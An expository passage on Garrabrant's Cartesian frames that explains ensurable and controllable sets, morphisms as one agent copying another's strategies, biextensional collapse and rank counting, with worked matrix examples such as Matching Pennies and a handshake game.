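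Ensurable sets nearly have the same property. Garrabrant also proves that a set is both ensurable and observable exactly when the agent has at least one option and every world in the matrix belongs to the set. Such a set represents a fact that is inevitable within the frame. If outputs were defined as the ensurable sets that are not inevitable, no output would be observable. The theorem about control is therefore a weaker reason to prefer control than it first appears.

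A better reason is that an output ought to belong to one side. If the agent controls S, the environment can neither ensure nor prevent S, because one side can never prevent what the other can ensure. So the agent and environment never control the same fact. But they can both ensure the same fact. In C₁, the agent can ensure that there is either an umbrella or rain by carrying the umbrella, and the environment can ensure it by making it rain.

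The guest with the promise illustrates another advantage. If ensurable sets counted as outputs, fish would be one of her outputs, even though the environment guarantees it and she has no choice about dinner.

In a reply to Ramana Kumar, who had found a counterexample to a claim about the controllable sets of combined agents, Garrabrant mentioned that controllable sets were a late addition. Later work has started from control, including *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024), which extends frames to several agents.

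### Assuming the meteor away

The meteor is the main problem for controllable sets, and Garrabrant's remedy is to assume there is no meteor. Garrabrant and colleagues define "assume" as an operation that keeps a chosen set of columns and deletes the others. It is the counterpart of "commit", which keeps some of the rows. Deleting the meteor column turns C₃ back into C₂. Over all five worlds, C₂ has eight controllable sets instead of four, because each of the four can include m or leave it out.

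One can also specify the columns through a set of worlds, and *cartesian frames definitions*, a forum page that collects definitions from Garrabrant's series, gives two ways to do this. Assume_S(C) keeps only the columns wholly inside S, while Assume_∖S(C) deletes only those columns. To remove the meteor, one can either keep only the columns wholly outside {m} or delete those wholly inside {m}, with the same result.

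The results differ for the driver. Deleting the columns that lie wholly inside {5} removes only the cloudy one, where both roads lead to 5. Her row sets become {1, 7} and {5}, so she now controls whether the outcome is 5. But if we keep only the columns that lie wholly outside {5}, none remain, because the highway leads to 5 in all weathers. The frame then has options but no environment states, so its agent controls every set, even the empty one. The assumption that the outcome isn't 5 contradicts one of her options, although it sounds like an assumption about the weather.

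Even a consistent assumption can give an agent control that it lacks in the original frame. In Matching Pennies, if we assume that the other player shows heads, the player controls whether the coins match. This shows what she could do if the other coin were known to be heads, but it is not evidence that she has this control in the original game. It is more natural to assume that there is no meteor, since every option has the same result in the meteor column. The modeller still has to decide which column to delete, and C₃ has no controllable sets to guide that choice.

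The ensurable sets of C₃, by contrast, already contain the answer. For any set S,

S is ensurable without the meteor column exactly when S ∪ {m} is ensurable with it.

In every row of C₃, the entry in the meteor column is m and the other entries are never m. The whole row therefore lies inside S ∪ {m} exactly when the entries outside the meteor column lie inside S. So the agent controls S, assuming no meteor, exactly when S ∪ {m} and (W∖S) ∪ {m} are both ensurable in C₃. For the umbrella, these sets are {ur, us, m} and {nr, ns, m}, and any supersets of them are also ensurable. The list of ensurable sets is therefore enough to work out what the agent would control without the meteor, whereas working it out from the list of controllable sets requires going back to the matrix.

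### Choosing between the rankings

Ensurable sets are the right way to compare agents when the question is what an agent can rely on, including the payoff it can secure in the worst case. For such questions, it doesn't matter whether a guarantee comes from the agent's own choice or from a promise. A guest who can eat only fish should prefer the promise to the choice between soup and salad.

Controllable sets are better for questions about which facts are up to the agent. If we want to know which guest's decision determined what she ate, the promised fish should not count. Such comparisons work best when the agents face the same background conditions, or when we state any assumption used to remove a condition along with the result. Otherwise, a single column like the meteor's can make a capable agent tie with a bystander.

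Controllable sets add nothing to ensurable sets as a test of whether one agent can copy another's strategies. Garrabrant proves that if D's agent can copy C's strategies, then every set ensurable in C is ensurable in D, and every set controllable in C is controllable in D. A failure of either inclusion therefore rules out copying. But the inclusion of ensurable sets fails whenever the inclusion of controllable sets does, and it can also fail when the inclusion of controllable sets holds.

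## What does it take to copy another agent's strategies?

To copy another agent, the copier needs, for each thing the other might do, an option of its own that leads to the same results. Having equally good guarantees isn't enough. Since the two agents may face different environments, we also need to decide which state of one environment corresponds to which state of the other. A morphism specifies both the matching options and the matching states. The term comes from category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies structures through the maps between them.

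### One equation for every option and state

Let C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆) be frames over the same set of worlds. A morphism from C to D is a pair of functions, g from A to B and h from F to E, such that

g(a) ⋆ f = a · h(f) for every a in A and every f in F.

D's agent matches each option a of C with an option g(a) of its own. If D's environment is in state f, choosing g(a) produces the same world that C's agent would have got by choosing a in state h(f). The function g maps C's options to D's, while h goes in the opposite direction, from D's environment states to C's.

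The translation h doesn't depend on a. One translation has to work for all of C's options at once, which is clearer with the quantifiers written out:

∃h ∀a ∃b ∀f: b⋆f = a·h(f).

The row test for the ensurable ranking is weaker, because it allows a different matching state e for each combination of a and f. An agent can pass it and still be unable to copy.

Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the definition with a morphism from the driver's frame with two roads to her frame with three. It sends the seaside road, the highway and each kind of weather to themselves. The countryside road corresponds to neither of her old options, which is allowed because g doesn't have to use all of D's rows.

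There is a simple way to look for a morphism by hand:

1. For each column of D, choose a column of C to stand in for it. A column of C can stand in for several columns of D or for none.
2. Write out the chosen columns of C side by side, in the order of D's columns.
3. Check whether every row of this new matrix is also a row of D.

The choice of columns is h, and the matching of rows is g. If some row of the new matrix isn't a row of D, that choice of columns fails, and we have to try another.

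Here is an example with four distinct worlds, adapted from a comment by Garrabrant. Call the larger frame N and the smaller one M:

| N | e₀ | e₁ | e₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a₀** | w₀ | w₁ | w₂ |
| **a₁** | w₀ | w₁ | w₃ |
| **a₂** | w₂ | w₃ | w₀ |

| M | f₀ | f₁ |
|---|---|---|
| **b₀** | w₀ | w₁ |
| **b₁** | w₂ | w₃ |

M's agent can copy N's, although N has more rows. If column e₀ of N stands in for column f₀ of M, and e₁ for f₁, then the first two rows of N are both w₀, w₁ in those columns, so b₀ matches both, and b₁ matches the third. No column of M corresponds to e₂, so the contents of e₂ don't matter. Garrabrant points out that we can keep duplicating rows of M and adding columns to tell the duplicates apart, so M's agent can copy the agents of infinitely many frames over the same four worlds, with no limit on their size.

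### An interface and a recipe

In *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames*, another post in the series, Garrabrant describes a morphism from C to D as either an interface that lets C's agent play D's game or a recipe that D's agent can use to copy C's strategies.

The interface is the matrix from step 2 of the method above. It is itself a frame, with C's options as its rows, D's environment states as its columns, and a·h(f) as the entry for a and f. For C's agent, each state f has the same effects as the state h(f) in C. For D's environment, each option a has the same effects as D's option g(a), because a·h(f) equals g(a)⋆f. C's agent and D's environment can therefore each act as though they were still in their original frames.

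For the second reading, suppose D's agent wants to do what C's agent would do. If C's agent would pick option a, D's agent picks g(a). It doesn't need to know the state f of its own environment or work out h(f). The function h shows that the copy is faithful, because h(f) is a state of C's environment in which a would have had the same result.

Garrabrant takes this as a reason to call D's agent at least as strong as C's. The case is clearest when g sends different options to different options and h sends different states to different states. Apart from the labels, D is then C with some rows added and some columns removed, so D's agent has more options and faces fewer environment states. If g or h sends two options or states to the same one, we can duplicate rows of D or columns of C until neither does.

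He cautions that some of the missing columns might have been good for the agent, so D's agent isn't always better off than C's. But in a zero-sum game, where the environment's interests are exactly opposed to the agent's, losing columns can't hurt the agent.

### The student and the test

Garrabrant's main example is a student who can either stay up late studying for a test or ignore it. If she ignores it, her final grade is a C+. If she studies, she may oversleep and get a bad grade, x. If she studies and wakes up on time, her grade is y with a typical teacher and z with an unusually demanding one. We assume x, y, z, C+ and A+ are all different grades.

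| Today | oversleeps | typical teacher | demanding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| **study** | x | y | z |
| **ignore** | C+ | C+ | C+ |

Yesterday she had a third option, which was to copy another student's answers and be sure of an A+. She decided against it, so it is missing from today's frame.

| Yesterday | oversleeps | typical teacher | demanding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| **study** | x | y | z |
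| **ignore** | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| **cheat** | A+ | A+ | A+ |

In the last frame, she has today's options and also knows that her teacher is demanding. Garrabrant describes this as a promise from the environment. The promise doesn't rule out oversleeping, so the oversleeping column stays.

| Promise | oversleeps | demanding teacher |
|---|---|---|
| **study** | x | z |
| **ignore** | C+ | C+ |

There is a morphism from Today to each of the other frames:

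| Morphism | g (options) | h (environment states) |
|---|---|---|
| Today to Yesterday | study ↦ study, ignore ↦ ignore | oversleeps ↦ oversleeps, typical ↦ typical, demanding ↦ demanding |
| Today to Promise | study ↦ study, ignore ↦ ignore | oversleeps ↦ oversleeps, demanding ↦ demanding |

The first morphism has to satisfy six equations, one for each of today's two options in each of yesterday's three states. They all hold because the top two rows of Yesterday match the rows of Today. The second morphism has to satisfy four equations, one of which holds because studying under a demanding teacher leads to z in both frames. The state with a typical teacher is left over in Today, just as e₂ was in N.

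Neither of the two stronger students can copy the other:

- **From Yesterday to Promise.** Cheating leads to A+ in every state of Yesterday. Whatever h is, the option that answers it would have to lead to A+ in both states of Promise, and A+ doesn't appear in that frame.
- **From Promise to Yesterday.** Studying leads only to x or z in Promise, so the option that answers it could lead only to x or z in Yesterday. But studying in Yesterday leads to y with a typical teacher, ignoring the test leads to C+, and cheating leads to A+.

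Yesterday's student is stronger than today's because they have more options, and the student with the promise is stronger than today's because they have fewer environment states to worry about. Garrabrant concedes that his phrase "at least as strong" conflates these two ideas.

The promise may also be bad news. If y is the best grade she can get by studying, learning that her teacher is demanding rules out the outcome she hoped for. Her frame still ranks higher, because she can ensure everything she could before and now also {x, z}.

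In the umbrella frames, seeing the weather added rows. The student with the promise has already learned something about her teacher, so her frame loses a column instead. In both cases there is a morphism from the less informed agent's frame to the better informed agent's frame.

### Guarantees as morphisms

Let b be the single option in the bystander's frame 1_S. The frame's environment states are the worlds in S, and b ⋆ s = s for each of them. Garrabrant uses this frame to restate the definition of an ensurable set:

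S is ensurable in C exactly when there is a morphism from 1_S to C.

Suppose first that there is a morphism (g, h) from 1_S to C. The function g sends b to some option a of C, and h sends each state e of C to a world in S. The equation for a morphism then becomes

a · e = b ⋆ h(e) = h(e).

Every entry in row a is therefore in S, so C's agent can ensure S by picking a. Conversely, suppose C has an option a whose row has only entries in S. Let g(b) = a and h(e) = a·e. Each h(e) is in S, so h is a valid translation, and the equation holds for every e.

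The proof also shows that there is one morphism for each row inside S. The one-option frame for {1, 5, 7} has two morphisms to the driver's frame with two roads. One maps the single option to the seaside road and translates rain to 1, cloud to 5 and sun to 7. The other maps it to the highway and translates all three to 5. The one-option frame for {5} has only the second kind, because the seaside road can also lead to 1 or 7.

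Likewise, C's agent can prevent S exactly when there is a morphism from the one-option frame for W∖S to C. It can control S exactly when there is a morphism to C from the test frame 2_S. If C has a row a inside S and a row b outside it, each state e of C gives a pair of worlds, a·e in S and b·e outside. The frame 2_S has a column for every such pair, so h can send e to the column for its pair. Conversely, any morphism from 2_S to C sends its two options to a row inside S and a row outside it.

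### Why copying implies matching guarantees

Morphisms can be chained. Suppose (g₀, h₀) is a morphism from C to D and (g₁, h₁) is a morphism from D to a third frame K, whose rule is •. To get from C to K, we apply g₀ and then g₁ to the options, and h₁ and then h₀ to the environment states. For any option a of C and any environment state k of K,

a · h₀(h₁(k)) = g₀(a) ⋆ h₁(k) = g₁(g₀(a)) • k.

The first step uses the first morphism's equation, and the second step uses the second morphism's. The combined pair is therefore a morphism from C to K. Every frame also has a morphism to itself that leaves everything in place, so "can copy" is a preorder, like the ensurable ranking.

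The main result takes only one more line:

If there is a morphism from C to D, then Ensure(C) ⊆ Ensure(D).

Garrabrant proves that if there is a morphism from C to D, then D's agent can ensure every set that C's agent can. If C's agent can ensure a set S, there is a morphism from 1_S to C. Composing this with the morphism from C to D gives a morphism from 1_S to D, so D's agent can ensure S too. In terms of copying, C's agent can copy the agent of 1_S, who is a bystander, and D's agent can copy C's agent, so D's agent can also copy the bystander.

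The row test gives a second proof. Every entry in row g(a) of D has the form a·h(f), so it is also an entry in row a of C. Hence R(g(a)) ⊆ R(a), as the row test requires. By choosing g(a), D's agent gets every guarantee that a provided, and possibly more, because h may leave out some of C's states.

In the umbrella frames, each strict ranking comes from a morphism. In C₄, the agent is blind and faces the meteor. Adding two rows for the conditional options gives C₃, and then removing the meteor column gives C₂. Composing the morphisms for these two steps gives a morphism from C₄ to C₂. Another route removes the meteor first, which gives C₁, and then adds the conditional options.

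### Ruling out copying

The theorem is most useful in reverse, since a single unmatched guarantee rules out copying. This makes both checks on the student very short. Of the two students, only yesterday's can ensure {A+}, so the student with the promise can't copy yesterday's student. Copying also fails in the other direction, because only the student with the promise can ensure {x, z}.

The same argument settles the mistake about transposed frames in the comments under Garrabrant's post. Rob Bensinger's list of frames with a morphism to a two-by-two frame like M correctly included M itself, the one-option frames for {w₀, w₁} and {w₂, w₃}, and the frame with no options, from which a morphism runs to any frame because there are no equations to satisfy. It also included the transpose of M:

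| M\* | b₀ | b₁ |
|---|---|---|
| **f₀** | w₀ | w₂ |
| **f₁** | w₁ | w₃ |

One could refute this directly by finding an equation that fails for each of the 16 pairs of g and h, with four choices for each map. It is quicker to compare ensurable sets, as Garrabrant did in his reply. The agent of M\* can ensure {w₀, w₂} by picking f₀, but M's agent can't ensure that set, since b₀ can lead to w₁ and b₁ can lead to w₃. There is no morphism in the other direction either, because M's agent can ensure {w₀, w₁} and the agent of M\* can't.

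A quick refutation is much more useful for larger frames. *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames* mentions no efficient general method for deciding whether a morphism exists, and conjectures that the problem might be NP-complete. Problems in NP are those for which a proposed solution is quick to check, and the NP-complete ones are the hardest of these. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem. A proposed morphism is quick to check, since there is one equation for each pair of an option of C and a state of D, but there can be far too many possible translations to try them all. For two frames with 100 rows and 100 columns each, there are 100¹⁰⁰ choices of h, a number with 201 digits.

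The conjecture is true. One can prove it by turning a well-known NP-complete problem into a question about morphisms. Take a network of points, some of them joined by links, and ask whether we can give each point one of three colours so that linked points always have different colours. From the network, build two frames whose worlds are the points, the three colours and a blank:

- **C** has an option for each point. In one environment state, each option leads to its own point. For every link and every way of giving its two ends different colours, there is another state in which the two ends lead to those colours and all other options lead to the blank.
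- **D** has an option for each combination of a point and a colour. In one environment state, each option leads to its point. For every link there is another state, in which the options for its two ends lead to their colours and all other options lead to the blank.

Suppose there is a morphism from C to D. The state of D in which options lead to points must translate to the only state of C in which options lead to points. So g must send each point to that same point combined with some colour, and this colours the network. Each link's state in D must translate to a state of C in which the link's two ends lead to the colours g gave them, and C has such a state only if those colours differ. The colouring is therefore valid. Conversely, any valid colouring gives a morphism by the same rules. For three points all linked to each other, C has 3 rows and 19 columns, and D has 9 rows and 4 columns.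 The frames grow only polynomially with the network, so a fast general method for finding morphisms would also be a fast method for colouring networks.

D passes the row test against C whether or not the colouring exists, so comparing ensurable sets can't settle this question. But when the row test fails, copying is impossible, and there is no need to try any of the 100¹⁰⁰ translations.

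## Does the ranking change when duplicate rows and columns are removed?

Deleting the extra copies of repeated rows and columns leaves the agent's rank unchanged, because the agent can still ensure, prevent and control exactly the same sets. It also shortens the row test and the search for a morphism. Two frames are biextensionally equivalent if deleting their duplicates leaves the same matrix, apart from labels and order. Equivalent frames therefore have the same rank, but even with only two worlds, infinitely many inequivalent frames also share a single rank.

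### Collapsing a matrix

Options a₀ and a₁ are duplicates if a₀·e = a₁·e for every environment state e. Environment states e₀ and e₁ are duplicates if a·e₀ = a·e₁ for every option a. We form the biextensional collapse of a frame C, written Ĉ, by keeping one option from each group of duplicate options and one state from each group of duplicate states.

Here is an example adapted from Garrabrant. Someone decides whether to stay home or go for a walk and, quite separately, whether to think about green or red. Outside there may be no bears, sleeping bears or waking bears. The worlds record only whether she is at home (h) or walking (w), and whether the day is safe (s) or has bears awake (b):

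| | no bears | bears asleep | bears awake |
|---|---|---|---|
| **green, home** | hs | hs | hb |
| **green, walk** | ws | ws | wb |
| **red, home** | hs | hs | hb |
| **red, walk** | ws | ws | wb |

The two "home" rows agree in every column, and so do the two "walk" rows. Deleting the rows for red leaves this:

| | no bears | bears asleep | bears awake |
|---|---|---|---|
| **home** | hs | hs | hb |
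| **walk** | ws | ws | wb |

Now the first two columns agree in both rows, so we delete one of them:

| | safe | bears awake |
|---|---|---|
| **home** | hs | hb |
| **walk** | ws | wb |

No duplicates remain, so this matrix is the collapse. Removing duplicate columns first would have given the same matrix, because deleting a duplicate row leaves an identical row in place, and any two columns that differed in the deleted row still differ in the remaining one.

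Columns have to agree in every row to count as duplicates. Suppose we recorded bears only when she goes for a walk, so that hs and hb were the same world. The last two columns would then agree in the "home" row but still differ in the "walk" row, so both would stay.

If a frame has no options, all its environment states are duplicates, because there is no row in which they could differ. Every frame with environment states but no options therefore collapses to 0. Likewise, every frame with options but no environment states collapses to ⊤. There is nothing to remove from the frame with neither, which Garrabrant calls null.

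### Why the copies don't count

Options with identical rows lead to the same world in every environment state, so within the frame only their labels differ. Thinking about red and thinking about green are different states of mind, but they have identical rows in the walker's matrix because its worlds don't include that difference.

Garrabrant works with frames only up to this equivalence because he wants to emphasize differences between worlds instead of labels for options and environment states. A frame is only one of many ways to divide up the world, so he doesn't want to treat its options and states as things that exist in their own right. We lose little by this, because worlds can include facts about the agent. If it matters what the walker thinks about, we can include the colour on her mind in the description of each world. All four of her rows then differ, so the collapse keeps them.

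The collapse discards the number of copies, which matters to anyone who wants to assign probabilities to the environment states. If the walker's three environment states are equally likely, the chance that the bears are awake is one in three. Treating the collapsed frame's two states as equally likely would raise it to one in two. To avoid this mistake, one has to assign the probabilities before the collapse and add them when merging columns. The ensurable ranking doesn't have this problem, because a guarantee has to hold in every environment state, however likely each one is.

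### Equivalence as a round trip

An isomorphism is a morphism (g, h) in which g and h are one-to-one correspondences. Two frames are isomorphic when they have the same matrix apart from the labels and order of the rows and columns. They are biextensionally equivalent when their collapses are isomorphic.

The page *cartesian frames definitions* gives an equivalent definition in terms of morphisms. Two morphisms from C to D are homotopic if combining the first one's map of options with the second one's map of environment states also gives a morphism. C and D are homotopy equivalent if there are morphisms from C to D and from D to C such that composing them in either order gives a morphism homotopic to the identity morphism.

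To see what this means, suppose the round trip from C sends option a to option a′. If the round trip is homotopic to leaving everything in place, then we can combine its map of options with the map that leaves every environment state alone. The equation for a morphism becomes

a′·e = a·e for every e.

So the maps send a back to itself or to a duplicate. Combining the maps the other way round also gives a morphism, so each environment state also returns to itself or to a duplicate.

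This explains why the two definitions agree. If C and D have the same collapse, we can send each option to one with the same row in the collapse, and do likewise for the states. Every round trip then ends on a duplicate of where it started. Conversely, morphisms send duplicates to duplicates. If a₀ and a₁ are duplicates, then

g(a₀)⋆f = a₀·h(f) = a₁·h(f) = g(a₁)⋆f,

and a similar calculation works for states. When every round trip ends on a duplicate, the morphisms therefore pair off the groups of duplicates in C with those in D, and the two collapses are isomorphic.

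Matching Pennies has a morphism to itself that turns over both coins, so matching coins still match. This morphism isn't homotopic to the identity morphism. If we combine its map of options with the identity's map of the other player's coin, only one coin turns over, and matching coins no longer match.

### Two proofs that the rank stays the same

The claim is that if C and D are biextensionally equivalent, then Ensure(C) = Ensure(D), Prevent(C) = Prevent(D) and Ctrl(C) = Ctrl(D).

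The first proof uses the matrix. Deleting a duplicate row doesn't change the collection of row sets, because the remaining copy has the same row set. Deleting a duplicate column doesn't remove any world from a row set, because the remaining copy has the same entry in every row. C therefore has the same row sets as Ĉ, and D has the same row sets as D̂. Since Ĉ and D̂ differ only in labels and order, C and D have the same row sets. The row sets determine all three families, so C and D have the same families too.

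The second proof, which Garrabrant uses, relies on morphisms. Equivalent frames C and D have morphisms in both directions. The one from C to D gives Ensure(C) ⊆ Ensure(D), and the one from D to C gives the reverse inclusion, so the ensurable sets are equal. The ensurable sets determine the preventable and controllable ones, so those are equal too.

The matrix proof also shows that equivalent frames have identical row sets, which the theorem doesn't require and the proof by morphisms doesn't show. The proof by morphisms doesn't use the condition on round trips, so unlike the matrix proof, it applies to any two agents that can copy each other, even if their frames aren't equivalent.

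The ranking is therefore well defined on classes of equivalent frames. If D ranks at least as high as C, it still does when we replace either frame with an equivalent one. The same holds for copying, because if C′ is equivalent to C and D′ is equivalent to D, then a morphism from C to D gives one from C′ to D′, by way of C and D.

Collapsing two frames before comparing them therefore doesn't change the result, and it can save a lot of work. Suppose two frames each have 100 rows and 100 columns, but only ten different rows and ten different columns. Collapsing them reduces the number of possible translations between their environment states from 100¹⁰⁰ to 10¹⁰.

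### From identical matrices to equal control

We now have five ways in which two agents can match. Each line of this table implies the next, and the last column gives a pair of frames that satisfies its own line but not the line above:

| Relation | What it requires | Example that fails the line above |
|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic | the same matrix, apart from labels and order | |
| Biextensionally equivalent | isomorphic collapses | the walker's first and last matrices |
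| Morphisms both ways | each agent can copy the other | the handshake frame and 1_{x} |
| Same ensurable sets | equal rank | Matching Pennies and the bystander's frame 1_W |
| Same controllable sets | control over the same facts | 1_{x} and 1_{y} |

The walker's first matrix has four rows and three columns and her last has two rows and two columns, so they can't be isomorphic. The bystander ties with a player in Matching Pennies but can't copy her, because the bystander has only one option and the player's two options give different results in every column. The agents of 1_{x} and 1_{y} both control nothing, but only the first can ensure {x}.

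### The handshake

The remaining example comes from *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames*. The default outcome is x, and the agent and its environment can bring about y only by cooperating, as in a handshake. Call this frame H:

| H | accept | refuse |
|---|---|---|
| **offer** | y | x |
| **withhold** | x | x |

The other frame is 1_{x}, which has one option, one environment state and the single entry x. There is a morphism in each direction:

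| Morphism | g (options) | h (environment states) |
|---|---|---|
| H to 1_{x} | offer and withhold ↦ the only option | the only state ↦ refuse |
| 1_{x} to H | the only option ↦ withhold | accept and refuse ↦ the only state |

The first morphism works because both of H's options lead to x when the environment refuses. The second works because withholding leads to x whatever the environment does.

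H and 1_{x} aren't equivalent, since H has no duplicate rows or columns to delete and is larger than 1_{x}. Going from H to 1_{x} and back also shows this, because it turns "offer" into "withhold", which has a different row. The row sets of "offer" and "withhold" are {x, y} and {x}, while the only row set of 1_{x} is {x}. The extra row set {x, y} doesn't affect H's rank because it contains {x}.

Garrabrant uses this pair to separate the two senses of "stronger" that came up with the student. The agent of 1_{x} is stronger in the sense that it faces fewer obstacles, because its frame is H with a promise from the environment to refuse. The agent of H is stronger in the sense that it has more options. It can still get x by withholding, and it can also try for y, whereas 1_{x} can be seen as H with a commitment from the agent to withhold.

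In the student example, the two senses of "stronger" applied to different pairs of frames. In the handshake example, each agent is stronger than the other in one sense, and a morphism doesn't distinguish between the senses, so the agents tie.

If y is worth more than x, the tie hides a difference between the two agents, since only H's agent has any chance of getting y. But the environment may not allow y, so the best worst-case payoff for H's agent is the value of x, the same as for the agent of 1_{x}.

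Frames that tie in this way can have different observable sets, although Garrabrant proves that equivalent frames have the same ones. The agent of 1_{x} can observe {x}, because it has only one option and so has no different policies to combine. The agent of H can't observe {x}, because it would need an option that acts like offering in x and like withholding in y. If the environment accepts, offering leads to y and withholding leads to x, so such an option could lead to neither world without contradiction.

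The same construction works with much larger frames. We can add a row of x's to any matrix, and then a column of x's. The new row gives a morphism from 1_{x} to the resulting frame, and the new column gives a morphism back.

For example, suppose two people may play chess, but either can refuse, and let x be the world in which they don't play. The matrix has a row for each of the first player's complete strategies and one for refusing, and its columns list the same options for her opponent. She and the agent of 1_{x} can copy each other, however complicated the rest of the matrix is. Even if she had a strategy that always won at chess, she couldn't ensure a win, because her opponent might refuse to play.

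### Counting the ranks

For small frames, we can count how many distinctions each relation keeps. Let W = {x, y}, and consider only frames with one or two options and one or two environment states. Up to isomorphism there are 15 of them. Deleting duplicates leaves these seven, with slashes between rows:

| Collapsed matrix | Description | Can ensure |
|---|---|---|
| x / y | decides between x and y | {x}, {y}, W |
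| x | has a promise of x | {x}, W |
| y x / x x | the handshake frame | {x}, W |
| y | has a promise of y | {y}, W |
| x y / y y | the handshake frame with x and y exchanged | {y}, W |
| x y | a bystander | W |
| x y / y x | Matching Pennies | W |

Each handshake frame has morphisms to and from the promise frame above it, so grouping agents that can copy each other reduces the seven to five. Ranking these five by ensurable sets gives four ranks, because the bystander and the player in Matching Pennies tie. Ranking them by controllable sets gives only two, because only the agent that decides between x and y controls anything.

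If we allow larger frames, no further ranks appear over two worlds, except for frames with no options or no environment states. Such frames account for exactly two of the ranks over any finite W, so to count the rest we subtract 2 from each Dedekind number:

| Worlds | Ranks by ensurable sets | Ranks by controllable sets |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 18 | 8 |
| 4 | 166 | 57 |

The controllable counts are one lower than those for all frames, because only agents that have options but face no environment states control every set. Agents with no options share a rank with some agents that have options, because both control nothing.

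For three worlds, we can check the figure of 18 by listing the smallest sets that an agent can ensure, meaning those that contain no smaller ensurable set. There are eight kinds of list:

| Smallest ensurable sets | Example matrix | Ranks of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| W itself | x y z | 1 |
| one pair of worlds | x y | 3 |
| two pairs | x y / x z | 3 |
| all three pairs | x y / x z / y z | 1 |
| one single world | x | 3 |
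| one single world and the pair of the other two | x x / y z | 3 |
| two single worlds | x / y | 3 |
| three single worlds | x / y / z | 1 |

The example matrices show how to build a frame for any rank. We write one row for each of the smallest ensurable sets and repeat entries where a row is too short. No row needs more columns than there are worlds, so every rank over a finite W contains a fairly small frame.

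There is no such limit on the number of inequivalent frames, even over two worlds. Suppose the environment picks a number from 1 to n and the agent has to guess it. Let x be the world in which the guess is right and y the world in which it is wrong. The matrix has n rows and n columns, with x on the diagonal and y everywhere else. When n is 2, this is the matrix of Matching Pennies, and when n is 3 it looks like this:

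| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **guess 1** | x | y | y |
| **guess 2** | y | x | y |
| **guess 3** | y | y | x |

No two rows are the same, since each has its x in a different column, and no two columns are the same either. Nothing can be deleted, so games with different values of n have collapses of different sizes and aren't equivalent. But when n is at least 2, every row contains both x and y, so the agent can ensure only W and has the lowest of the four ranks. Someone guessing a number from 1 to 2 therefore ties with someone guessing a number from 1 to a million, and both tie with a bystander.

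## Why can an agent match every guarantee of another and still be unable to copy it?

An agent that can copy another can match all of its guarantees, but the converse is false. Garrabrant remarks that the existence of a morphism is a stronger condition than having the larger family of ensurable sets. In the earlier example, the bystander has the same guarantees as the player in Matching Pennies but can't copy her. From here on, M is Matching Pennies and N is the bystander's frame, not the larger pair of frames that had those names earlier.

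### The smallest proof

As before, x is the world in which the coins match and y the world in which they differ.

| M | heads | tails |
|---|---|---|
| **heads** | x | y |
| **tails** | y | x |

| N | f₀ | f₁ |
|---|---|---|
| **watch** | x | y |

Every row set in either frame is {x, y}, so each agent can ensure {x, y} and nothing else.

A morphism from M to N would let the bystander copy the player. He has only one option, so g must send both heads and tails to "watch". For h, each column of N needs one of M's two columns to stand in for it, which leaves four candidates:

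| Stand-in for f₀ | Stand-in for f₁ | M's heads row becomes | M's tails row becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| heads | heads | x, x | y, y |
| heads | tails | x, y | y, x |
| tails | heads | y, x | x, y |
| tails | tails | y, y | x, x |

A morphism from M to N would have to turn both of M's rows into x, y, since that is N's only row. This doesn't happen on any line, so there is no such morphism. There is a morphism from N to M, because the player can copy the bystander by always showing heads.

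An agent with a promise of x ranks strictly above the player in Matching Pennies, since it can ensure {x}, but it can't copy her. So the bystander's low rank isn't what stops him from copying her. The seven collapsed matrices over two worlds with at most two rows and two columns form 20 ordered pairs of different frames in which the second ranks at least as high as the first. A morphism runs from the first to the second in 15 of these pairs. In the other five, the agent to be copied is always the player in Matching Pennies.

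### One translation or many

In the row test, once a and b are fixed, choosing a state e for each f amounts to choosing a function h from D's environment states to C's. We can therefore write the row test in the same form as the condition for copying:

- **Matching guarantees:** ∀a ∃h ∃b ∀f: b⋆f = a·h(f).
- **Copying:** ∃h ∀a ∃b ∀f: b⋆f = a·h(f).

Both use the same equation and differ only in whether we choose the translation h after or before we know which option a we are matching.

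Suppose C's agent commits to a single option, which deletes all the other rows. D ranks at least as high as C exactly when D's agent can copy every one-row frame produced this way, using a different translation for each if necessary. To copy C, D's agent needs a single translation that works for all of them.

The bystander can copy a player who has committed to heads by treating f₀ as the state in which the other player shows heads and f₁ as the state in which the other player shows tails. He can also copy a player who has committed to tails, but then he has to treat f₀ as tails and f₁ as heads. He cannot copy a player who is still free to choose, because f₀ would have to stand for heads and tails at once.

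Guarantees allow this switching because they concern one option at a time. An option of D guarantees everything that an option a of C does if each of its outcomes could also have happened under a, no matter which state of C's environment would have produced it. But in C itself, the environment is in the same state whichever option the agent picks, and a copy has to preserve this. If C has only one option, the two conditions are identical, so they can differ only when C's agent has a choice.

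### Comparing the environments as well

So far we have compared only the agents. But a morphism also has consequences for the environments, because, as Garrabrant notes, transposing the matrices turns a morphism (g, h) from C to D into a morphism (h, g) from D\* to C\*. If D's agent can copy C's agent, then C's environment can copy D's environment, so two inclusions must hold:

Ensure(C) ⊆ Ensure(D) and Ensure(D\*) ⊆ Ensure(C\*).

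The second inclusion means that the copier's environment can guarantee nothing that the original environment can't. The bystander fails this test because only his environment can decide whether the coins match. The second inclusion also fails for all five pairs above that have no morphism, so for those small frames, checking both inclusions is enough to tell whether copying is possible.

They no longer settle it for larger frames. Suppose the agent hides in one of three places and the environment searches one of them. Let x now be the world in which the agent stays hidden and y the world in which the environment finds it. Call this frame T:

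| T | search a | search b | search c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **hide in c** | x | x | y |
| **hide in b** | x | y | x |
| **hide in a** | y | x | x |

Every row and every column contains both worlds, so neither side can ensure anything except {x, y}. The same is true of M, so M and T tie on both sides. But there is no morphism in either direction:

- **From T to M.** Two columns of T would have to stand in for M's two columns, and every row would then have to read x, y or y, x. If we use the same column twice, every row reads x, x or y, y. If we use two different columns, there is a hiding place that neither search covers, and its row reads x, x. All nine translations fail.
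- **From M to T.** In each column of M, the player's two options lead to different worlds. The options that answer them in T would therefore have to lead to different worlds in every state. Each row of T has two x's and one y, so a row that differed from it everywhere would have one x and two y's, and T has no such row. All eight translations fail.

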